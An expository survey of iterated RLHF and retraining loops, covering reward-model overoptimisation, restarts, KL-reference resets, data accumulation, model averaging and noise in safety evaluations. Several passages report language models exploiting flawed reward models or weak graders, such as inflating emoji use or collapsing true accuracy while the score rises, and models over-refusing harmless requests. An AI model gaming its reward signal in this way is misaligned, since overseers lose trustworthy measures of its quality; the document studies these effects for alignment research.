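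To study overoptimisation, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then optimised language models against the first reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed at first, but later the second reward model's scores were lower. Flaws that both reward models shared would not show up in this gap.

Bai and colleagues then used their best language models to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and language models. To check that the benefit did not come only from more data, they compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the original collection, and the other drew equally from that collection, from models with answers filtered by a reward model, and from the iterated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the mixture. The final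 reward model agreed with people on 74% of the original comparisons but only 67% of those from the iterated models, so better answers were harder to rank.

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in weekly batches, and trained five successive versions. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if its training data do not include answers from the latest chat model.

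Touvron and colleagues also describe a regression caused by training only on the latest model's answers. The early versions used rejection sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune on those. For version 3, all of these answers came from version 2. The models had been improving overall, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best answers from all previous rounds. They report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures and had found the regression by reading the model's output.

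This regression concerned the answers used to train the language model, not the comparisons used to train the reward model. Each version started again from the base model, so the loss probably came from those answers, not version 2's weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta later took a different approach over six rounds, training the reward model on all the comparisons so far but using only the latest batches for DPO.

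### The experiment by Wolf and colleagues

Anthropic and Meta described what worked for them, but did not systematically compare the ways of carrying comparisons, reward models and weights into the next round. Wolf and colleagues did this in a simulation. Their language model had 410 million weights, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold judge with 7 billion weights took the place of people. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

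1. The current language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold judge marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers either add the new comparisons to earlier ones or use them alone.
4. They train a new reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint.
5. They either combine it with earlier reward models or use it alone.
6. They choose the language model's starting weights and train it against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm).

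During training, they regularly tested the language model on 2,000 unseen prompts and scored its responses with both the trained reward model and the gold judge. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except the one that restarted the language model and used only the latest comparisons and reward model, for which they used four. Four rounds with one seed took about 35 hours on a single processor, and scoring the results took about 18 more.

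When the researchers kept all comparisons and restarted the language model each time, the gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. For most methods, gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Average scores showed only part of the mismatch, because two reward models can give the same average while disagreeing about which answers are exceptionally good. Training pushes the language model toward those answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the language model's answers had become very different from those in the comparisons, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

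Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a very different language model, which then produces very different data. The convergence theorem for performative prediction therefore does not guarantee that this loop settles.

### Which comparisons to keep

Keeping all comparisons gave the best results, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's language model collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, fresh comparisons kept the score positive under every method of choosing comparisons, even when the researchers used only the latest ones.

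By then, keeping everything meant having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. To separate the amount of data from its age, another option draws 1,000 comparisons equally from all rounds. This did only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so most of the advantage of keeping everything seems to have come from having more comparisons rather than from old ones being especially useful.

More comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that for a simplified model the average gain in true quality is at most

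σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, the limit is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 4,000. With the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2, it would be about 5.5σ. Letting the language model move further without collecting more comparisons eventually stops raising the limit.

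Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 preferences from a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the formula fitted the average results well. But the proof assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on how good the answers are. In iterated RLHF, earlier preferences have already shaped the model that writes the pairs, so well-chosen new comparisons might improve the reward model more than the formula allows.

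### Whether to combine reward models

Wolf and colleagues tried combining all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking their lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70 million weights per reward model, none of these methods clearly improved on using the newest reward model alone.

Suppose the newest reward model has learned to give no extra points for ending an answer with praise, but three older ones still give 2. Averaging the four scores adds 1.5 points, so the language model still gains from adding praise. Taking the lowest score instead removes the bonus, but then a good answer gets a low score if even one reward model wrongly rates it low.

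With larger reward models (160 million weights), the average and lowest scores both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to those from keeping all comparisons. The finding that combining reward models adds little may apply only to very small ones. Using several also takes more compute, because each has to score every answer during training. Averaging their weights into one model avoids the extra compute.

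### Which weights to start from

Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. This removed any bad behavior the language model had learned in the previous round, while the reward model kept the information from the comparisons. But each language model has to make all its progress within one round of training.

Continuing to train the previous round's language model worked badly. The model overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted the language model improved every round. A better reward model was therefore not enough to repair a language model that had already overoptimised.

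Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes writes, so it can do little to improve a model that always uses the same bad style. Comparing two nearly identical answers is also uninformative. Bai and colleagues had foreseen this problem and collected comparisons from several saved versions of the model at once to keep the answers varied.

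The penalty did little to prevent it. At 200 nats, it took only 0.02 points off the average reward. In continued runs, the penalty was based on distance from the model at the start of the current round, so the total distance from the original model could keep growing.

The researchers also tried a compromise:

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × result of round k−1.

Here η is the fraction of the last round's change to keep. This blend improved steadily on average, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that, with more rounds than they tested, it might match or overtake restarting.

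Restarts also prevented most of the growth of artificial traits in the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, which had no reward model.

### What the simulation leaves uncertain

The gold judge always applies the same standard, while people disagree with each other and change their minds. The judge also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so if the language model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, training would reinforce the exploit and the final scores would rise. The experiment therefore shows how well a small reward model can learn to match a large one, which is easier than learning to match people's judgments.

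Wolf and colleagues chose a small language model partly because Gao and colleagues had found similar amounts of overoptimisation in language models of different sizes. But Gao and colleagues optimised against a fixed reward model, so their result does not show whether a larger language model would recover better over several rounds of training.

The reward models in the simulation were also smaller than the language model and were trained on far fewer comparisons than commercial developers collect. A developer with a million comparisons might gain less from keeping the old ones. A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the early overoptimisation that continued runs failed to recover from.

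### Fifteen versions at 70 billion weights

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from much larger models and real users. It describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed from January 2024 to April 2025. The language models and the main reward models had 70 billion weights. The team started each version again from Llama 3.1 and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. These two choices worked best in the simulation, but the team did not test the alternatives, so we can't tell whether the choices caused the project's success.

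The researchers measured how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators who compared the last answers in existing conversations. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Reward model's data up to | 23 Sept 2024 batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
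| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was much less accurate on comparisons collected less than a month later. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 51%. Users and the product were also changing, so changes in the language model may not explain all of this decline.

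Adding new comparisons restored the reward model's accuracy without reducing it on older batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant. If a developer changes what annotators should prefer, old comparisons may contradict new ones, and keeping them all could do harm.

Retraining did not end overoptimisation. The reward models rated version 12's answers above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. When Meta tested version 12 on users, usage among people who engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The share of answers with emojis had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Meta changed its instructions to annotators and its training data, and emoji use fell in later versions. It also began to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. There was no sign that this cycle of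 overshoot and correction repeated.

Another test supports using recent material. Nie and colleagues trained two language models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts increased use among engaged users by 10.6% relative to training on the older ones. However, the test varied the prompts used for reinforcement learning, not the comparisons used to train the reward model, and greater use doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot serves people better.

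Evidence about continuing from the last model is mixed at larger scale. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of preference training on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, without retraining a reward model. On their full set of user complaints, ordinary iterative DPO lowered the 14-billion-weight model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, from 52.3 to 51.4 between rounds. With their own method, which always used replies that users had complained about as the rejected answers, the score rose from 57.3 to 58.3. Continued training does not always fail, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would last, and they did not compare continuing with restarting.

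### Reward models that cannot learn the right answer

Fresh comparisons help only if the reward model can represent what people want. In the answer-length example, it has to learn that quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word can't learn this, however many comparisons the developers collect.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports small simulations in which iterated RLHF was particularly likely to fail when the reward model was too simple. In one simulation, the stand-in for the language model first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away. According to the paper's theory, the language model affects the reward model's next training data, but ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. The language model can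 therefore keep producing answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error.

Their remedy adds a correction to each answer's score, based on how the reward model is changing. In its simplest form, the correction is

score under the new reward model − score under the previous one.

If an answer's score fell when the reward model was retrained, the old model probably overrated it, and the new one may still overrate it. The correction therefore lowers the score further.

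Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of this correction for paired comparisons on a language model with 1 billion weights. A separate model compared the corrected model's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the usual way. The corrected model won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated judge's preferences to calculate the correction won 440 and lost 256, but developers would not have that information for every new answer. The researchers had trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn, so the benefit might be smaller with a fully trained one.

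## How regularisation and averaging change the loop

Retraining the reward model makes the training signal more accurate. A developer can also leave the signal unchanged and limit its effect by keeping each new model close to an older one or by combining several rounds. Both methods can reduce swings, but some versions also change where the loop settles, and others don't reduce drift.

### A penalty in the retraining loop

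Moritz Hardt studies a loop in which the outcome a model predicts has two parts. One is a stable signal f\*, such as the quality of a video, which does not depend on the model. The other comes from the model, because a platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, so people watch them for longer. If the current model predicts f(t), the average outcome is αf\* + βf(t), where α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the model's influence (not the smoothness constant in the earlier convergence condition).

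Plain retraining on squared error would make the next prediction equal to this average outcome, m. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, so for each video the developer chooses the number a that minimises

(a − m)² + δa².

The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). One round of retraining therefore gives

f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the resting point, αf\*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by β/(1 + δ), so the loop settles if |β| is below 1 + δ.

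If α = 1 and β = −1.5, high predictions strongly lower the outcome. Without a penalty, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by −1.5, so the swings grow. With a penalty of δ = 1, the multiplier is −0.75 and the swings shrink by a quarter each round. But the penalty also moves the resting point from 1/2.5, or 0.40 of the signal, to 1/3.5, or 0.29.

In this simple case the developer can undo the shift after two rounds. Starting from 0, the penalised loop goes to 0.5 and then 0.125. The second change is −0.75 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives β = −1.5. The developer can then calculate the unpenalised resting point, 0.40.

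Undoing the penalty would be a mistake if the influence is strong and positive. With α = 1 and β = 2, the stable point without a penalty is −f\*, which ranks the worst videos first. A penalty of δ = 2 makes the loop settle at +f\*, which ranks them correctly. Hardt also shows that rescaling every model to a fixed size, instead of penalising it, recovers the correct ranking under any positive influence, though more slowly when the influence is stronger.

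A video platform may need only the ranking of its videos, so it can accept predictions even if every one is too small. But a developer who wants a refusal rate of 5% needs the rate itself to be correct, so a shift in where the loop settles is an error.

### Anchoring to the original model or to the last one

If the original model predicts 0, Hardt's penalty is an anchor to the original model. The developer could instead penalise distance from the previous round's model, replacing δa² with δ(a − f(t))². The same calculation then gives

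f(t+1) = (αf\* + (β + δ)f(t))/(1 + δ).

The resting point is now αf\*/(1 − β), the same as without a penalty, because the anchor exerts no pull once the model stops moving. This table follows the example with β = −1.5, as multiples of the signal:

| Model | No penalty | Anchor to the original, δ = 1 | Anchor to the previous round, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
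| Round 2 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Round 3 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Round 4 | −1.63 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Resting point | 0.40, never reached | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Anchoring to the previous round has the same effect as lowering the gain to 1/(1 + δ), here 0.5. Like a lower gain, it can't stop a loop in which the model's influence β is above 1, because the multiplier (β + δ)/(1 + δ) stays above 1 however large δ is.

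Anchoring each round to the previous one also places no limit on total drift. In the earlier example, a steady push of half a point per round moved an unmeasured behaviour 12.5 points in 25 rounds. If every round also pulls the model a fifth of the way back towards the original, the drift levels off at 2 points. With random changes of one point per round, the same pull would make the typical distance from the original level off at 1.3 points. Without the pull, that distance would reach 5 points after 25 rounds.

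The same pull affects the behaviour the developer is trying to correct. In the refusal example, the original model refuses 12% of harmless requests and the target is 5%. If each round removes half the remaining error and the anchor then pulls the model a fifth of the way back towards 12%, the refusal rate settles at 7.3%. The developer could aim below 5% to compensate, or loosen the anchor and accept more drift.

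### Restarting from the original model

A restart changes the starting point of training, and an anchor the training objective. In Hardt's equation, a restart would make no difference because each round finds the single best model for the data from any starting point. Fine-tuning a neural network stops long before it reaches the best model, and the result depends on where it started.

Restarting from the original model does not work well when the corrections come only from the latest evaluation. Suppose the original model's rate is 12%, the target is 5%, and the developer adds enough training examples to reach the target. The next evaluation shows no error, so the developer adds no corrective examples, restarts from the original, and gets 12% again. The rate then alternates between 12% and 5%. With half-sized corrections it settles at about 9.7%, because each restart discards the previous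 correction. The developer therefore has to keep the earlier corrective data and add to it.

With that condition met, restarts have worked well in experiments. They made iterated RLHF more reliable for Wolf and colleagues and mostly prevented traits from growing in the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) compares two models that learn from their own successful answers, one starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint and the other from the base model. On average, the first reached only 96% of the second's performance. The paper suggests that reasoning patterns the fine-tuned model had already learned held it back.

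### KL penalties with a fixed or moving reference

When the anchor is a KL penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple formula, given in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026):

new probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the reference × exp(reward/c),

where c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference refuses 12% of harmless requests, answering earns one point more than refusing, and c is 1. Training then divides the odds of refusing by e, about 2.72, which lowers the rate to 4.8%. Further training with the same reward and reference would not lower it any more.

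The formula also implies that, at the ideal result, the divergence from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by c. In the example, the average reward rises by 0.072 and the divergence is 0.031 nats.

Suppose the developer resets the reference each round, using the latest model as the reference for the next. Every round then divides the odds of refusal by 2.72 again, and the refusal rate falls from 4.8% to 1.8% and then 0.7%. As *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) explains, the effects of the reward accumulate relative to the original model. Equivalently, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) state in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that i rounds with resets have the same ideal result as one round with a fixed reference and a penalty of c/i. Ten rounds with resets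 and c = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round with a penalty of only 0.1.

If a developer were aiming for a refusal rate of 5%, they would reverse the reward once the rate fell below that, so the effects of different rounds would partly cancel. The effects keep adding up when every round rewards the same trait. In Roe and colleagues' continual DPO runs, each cycle penalised distance from its starting model, and traits often still grew.

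### Why developers reset the reference

A fixed reference can also prevent changes the developer wants. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and earns one point more than every other answer. With c = 1 and a fixed reference, its probability can rise only to about 0.27%. With resets, it would reach 75% after eight rounds. But resets would raise the probability of a rare bad answer just as much if it wrongly earned the extra point.

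Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that weakening the penalty, though seemingly an easier solution, can fail. They analyse REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning method behind PPO. In their example, the original model gives the best answer at least once in six attempts on average. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero. This can happen when a common and fairly good answer crowds out the best one. The model then produces the best answer so rarely that training needs an enormous number of steps to recover it. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal model starts pulling the model back only after the best answer has become very rare.

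With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each round's problem easy, and still make large changes over many rounds. If every round reaches its ideal result, the gap between the model's average reward and the best possible one after t rounds is at most

c × ln(C)/t,

where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and c = 1, the gap is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Huang and colleagues prove a similar limit for rounds that come close enough to the ideal. Their full analysis of practical algorithms covers simplified models whose internal features stay fixed.

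These theorems define the best answer as the one the reward scores highest, so if the reward is wrong, resets move the model towards the wrong answers more efficiently.

### Experiments with resets and penalties

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarising Reddit posts, with a large gold reward model in place of people. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

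| Model | Fixed KL reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty, because none of the fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried on the 1-billion-weight model worked as well. They argue that long training between resets leads the model to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The trained reward model agreed better with the gold model in those regions. Reaching them required training past the point where the reward stopped rising, so resets took many more steps.

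The advantage carried over only partly to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets beat a fixed reference by half a point for the smallest model but lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the two larger ones. Resets also gave no consistent benefit with DPO. In both tasks the reward stayed fixed throughout a single training run, so the results do not cover rounds in which a developer evaluates the model and changes the data.

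How much a penalty helps depends on how easily a model can exploit its score. When a fixed rule checked answers to school maths problems, adding a KL penalty lowered the accuracy of a model with half a billion weights from 52.1% to 44.2%, and changed a larger model's by only half a point. When a weak language model graded the answers, training without a penalty reduced the larger model's true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Training with a KL penalty instead raised it to 55.5%, and directly penalising steep gradients raised it to 67.8%, although Ackermann and colleagues warn that this last method could also favour a region that is flat but wrong.

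### Averaging scores

The simplest thing to average is the score. Each round, the developer updates a running average of the measured error and corrects the model by a fraction g of that average:

new average = w × latest measured error + (1 − w) × old average.

With w = 0.5, the latest test counts for half, the one before for a quarter, and so on. Old scores describe models that the developer has already corrected, so the average lags behind the current model. Combining the two equations and leaving out noise gives

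e(t+1) = (1.5 − 0.5g)e(t) − 0.5e(t−1).

As with late scores, look for errors that every round multiplies by the same number z. They satisfy

z² − (1.5 − 0.5g)z + 0.5 = 0.

The solutions are real only if (1.5 − 0.5g)² is at least 2. As the gain rises from zero, this condition first fails just above 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, and the loop begins to overshoot. Without smoothing, overshoot starts only above a gain of 1. But smoothing also raises the gain at which the loop becomes unstable from 2 to 6, where z reaches −1, and the swings die out at any gain below that.

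At a gain of 0.5, for example, the unsmoothed loop never takes the refusal rate below the 5% target. If the developer starts the average at the first score, the smoothed loop takes the rate from 12% to 8.5%, 5.9%, 4.3% and 3.7% before it starts to rise again. The smoothed loop needs eight rounds to come within half a point of the target and stay there, while the unsmoothed loop needs four.

Smoothing also reduces the error that noise leaves in the model. The lasting variance falls from gσ²/(2 − g) to

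3gσ²/(6 − g).

At a gain of 0.5 on the 400-prompt test, smoothing lowers the typical error from 0.63 to 0.57 points. The developer could get the same reduction without smoothing by lowering the gain to 0.43, which would take five rounds and never overshoot. Smoothing is more useful as protection against misjudging the effect of a correction. If the gain turns out to be 2.5, the swings grow by half each round without smoothing and shrink by about 29% with it.

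Chip factories avoid most of this lag by subtracting the estimated effect of past adjustments from each measurement before averaging. A model developer can avoid it by testing the same checkpoint on several fresh sets of prompts, because all the scores then come from the current model. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the tests share, such as those from reusing the same 400 prompts.

### Keeping data from earlier rounds

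Retraining on all past outcomes ends the alternation between predicting 0 and 1, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. With squared error, the best prediction for all the data so far is the average of the outcomes:

| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Average of all outcomes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
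| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the model is retrained on all the data so far, the new outcome in round t makes up only 1/t of that data. This is like using a gain that falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. By round 100 the prediction stays within about 0.005 of 1/2, although the outcomes keep alternating.

The falling gain also stops the swings from growing in Hardt's example with β = −1.5. Retraining on the average of all past outcomes moves the prediction from 0 to 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.39, approaching 0.40. Averaging does not change the resting point, unlike a penalty for moving away from the original. Like other ways of taking smaller steps, it does not help when the influence is positive and greater than 1.

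*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) covers the case where the model has a weaker influence on its data. It establishes how quickly retraining on only the latest data can converge in the worst case, and proves that methods that also use older data can converge faster. In the paper's experiments, using data from earlier rounds also led to a stable point more effectively.

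Old data can also slow the loop. Hardt compares two ways of training a language model on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. Suppose 20% of each new batch is real. If the developer trains only on the newest batch, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a fifth each round, and about 1% of it remains after 20 rounds. If the developer instead adds each batch to a pool that began with one batch from the original model, about 58% remains, because the pool still contains the early models' text and each new batch changes it less than the last.

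This calculation assumes unlimited samples. With small samples, a pool has a large advantage because it limits random drift. In the earlier example, each model copied the share of flattery in 100 of its predecessor's answers, and after 20 rounds the share was typically 17 points from where it began. If each new model instead learns from all the answers so far, including 100 original ones, the typical distance is about 3 points. But the pool also preserves early mistakes, so the developer may need to remove bad examples by hand.

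Experiments with language models often change the age and the amount of the data at the same time. When Wolf and colleagues kept all comparisons, for example, the reward model also had more data to learn from. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) found that models trained on their own solutions improved when solutions accumulated over rounds. To separate the two effects, the researchers then replaced the whole dataset every round and kept one solution per question. The models still improved, so accumulation was not necessary in that setting.

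### Choosing at random among models

A developer can also keep several models in service and choose one at random for each user. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture can be stable even when no single model is. A mixture is stable if, on the data it produces, no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture.

Their theorem depends on regret. After T rounds, regret is the total loss of the models the developer used, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret method keeps this total growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The theorem says that an equal mixture of all T models is stable to within

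regret/T,

in expectation over the data. This holds however strongly or abruptly the data respond to the model.

Most of the proof follows from the definitions. A mixture that uses each model equally often produces, on average, the same data as the T rounds did. A fixed model would therefore do better on the mixture's data if and only if it would have done better over those rounds, which is what regret measures. The rest of the proof shows that sampling noise does not bias the comparison.

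The alternating example shows why the method must have no regret. Latest-only training predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and has a loss of 1 every round, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes. The regret therefore grows by 3/4 per round, and a random choice between the latest-only models still has a loss of 1. Training on all past data gives an average loss of about 0.275 over 100 rounds, close to the 0.25 of the best fixed prediction, so a random choice among the resulting models is nearly stable.

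Averaging the models into one would not produce a stable model here. The first 100 predictions under the accumulating method average 0.49. A single model that always predicted 0.49 would make every outcome 1, so retraining would move its prediction to 1. The random mixture instead produces both outcomes about equally often, because each outcome depends on which model is used. Farina and Perdomo cite Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's earlier result that averaged weights are stable, but it requires weak influence and a smooth, strongly convex loss.

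The theorem is less useful in practice for language models. The standard no-regret guarantees require a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. An equal mixture also keeps every early model in use, including any that answered dangerous requests. If half the models refuse 3% of harmless requests and half refuse 7%, the average is 5%, but each user gets a model that refuses either 3% or 7%.

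A guarantee for a mixture of models from different rounds may not hold for the newest model. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a result for training with reference resets that applies to an answer from a randomly chosen round, and notes that this differs from deploying the final model. Its separate guarantee for the final model needs further conditions, including rewards that take only two values.

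### Averaging weights

Weight averaging produces a single model. For the last m checkpoints the formula is

averaged weights = (θ(t) + θ(t−1) + … + θ(t−m+1))/m,

calculated separately for every weight. If two similar checkpoints refuse 3% and 7% of harmless requests, and the log-odds of refusing change steadily between them, their average refuses about 4.6%. Fixing m in advance also means that the developer doesn't pick the checkpoint with the luckiest score.

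Averaging checkpoints can fail when their weights are far apart. In the two-weight network from the discussion of drift, the output depends on the product of the weights. The pairs 2 and 3, and −2 and −3, both give a product of 6, but averaging the two pairs gives weights of 0 and 0, whose product is 0.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) averages weights over windows of 2 to 20 pretraining checkpoints to steady benchmark scores that fluctuate between checkpoints. It also tries a majority vote among the same checkpoints, which avoids errors from mixing weights but requires every checkpoint to answer each question. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints come from one continuous run, so they are probably more alike than models from separate rounds of correction.

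Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original gives up part of the change in exchange for recovering lost abilities. Sun and colleagues tried this as a baseline for their method of protecting general ability. Another baseline added 10,000 general examples to the safety data. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and DPO, where higher is better on every test:

| Test | Original model | Safety training | Averaged with the original | General data added |
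|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Averaging recovered 69% of the loss in instruction-following but lost 44% of the gain on StrongREJECT and 32% of the gain on WildChat. It recovered a larger share than it lost, but a developer who had just fixed a safety problem might have to fix it again. Adding general data fully restored factual accuracy but only partly restored instruction-following. With SFT alone, it also raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

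*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging failed to reduce forgetting even in the simple case of two networks, which surprised the researchers. Averaging weights takes little compute, but the developer has to evaluate the averaged model as a new one, because the original models' scores do not reliably predict its scores.

### Effects and costs compared

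| Remedy | Oscillation | Drift | Overfitting to the evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor to the original model | Damps swings | Limits total movement | Limits how far training can exploit a flawed score | Can settle short of the target |
| Anchor to the previous round | Damps swings around a fixed target | Slows it, without a limit | Slows it, without a limit | More rounds |
| Restart from the original model | Can cause swings unless earlier corrections stay in the data | Removes changes carried only by the weights | Leaves test-specific data in place | Repeats earlier training every round |
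| Smoothed scores | Cause overshoot at lower gains but keep higher gains stable | No effect on unmeasured behaviour | No effect on errors from reused prompts | Slower response |
| All past data | Damps swings by giving each round less weight | Reduces random drift but preserves early mistakes | No protection if all the data come from one test | Growing datasets and slower correction |
| Random choice among models | Evens out the average, though single models still differ | Keeps early and late models in use | No protection | Several models to run, and inconsistent behaviour |
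| Averaged weights | Can cancel swings between similar checkpoints | Reduces it if the average includes the original | Avoids picking the luckiest checkpoint | Can undo wanted changes, and needs a new evaluation |

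## Measuring the dynamics over rounds

To show that a loop oscillates or drifts, a developer has to separate changes in the model from chance variation in its scores. Chance also affects the fine-tuned model itself, because two training runs on the same data produce different models.

### Variation between identical training runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control the randomness in training. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and scored it by the share it fulfilled.

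In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Randomly sampling words in the answers contributed to that gap, but scores also differed between seeds when the models always chose the most likely word. Scoring one checkpoint five times also gave varying results, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more than the originals'.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports better agreement between seeds in models of 8 and 9 billion weights, though its margins of error were several points wide. One unmodified model's scores also differed by up to 3 points between servers. A developer who changes servers between rounds could mistake that difference for an effect of training.

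Each round of the loop is a new training run, so training adds its own random error to the true refusal rate. If the standard deviation of that error is τ, the lasting variance of the true rate becomes

V = (g²σ² + τ²)/(g(2 − g)).

On the 400-prompt test with a gain of 0.5, a τ of half a point raises the typical error from 0.63 to 0.85 points. At a gain of 0.1, the same τ raises it from 0.25 to about 1.2 points, because training errors build up when corrections are weak. A larger test reduces σ but not τ.

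### Variation between scorings of one checkpoint

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. A grading model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same label. Even with randomness set to zero, the labels for 5% to 12% of requests changed between seeds, partly because the grading model was inconsistent.

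*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same prompt differently each time, and data noise comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose that, of the 400 harmless prompts, a model refuses each of 40 half the time and always answers the other 360. Its refusal rate is 5%, with 0.79 points of prediction noise and 0.75 points of data noise. The combined standard error is √(0.79² + 0.75²), or 1.09 points, the same as before.

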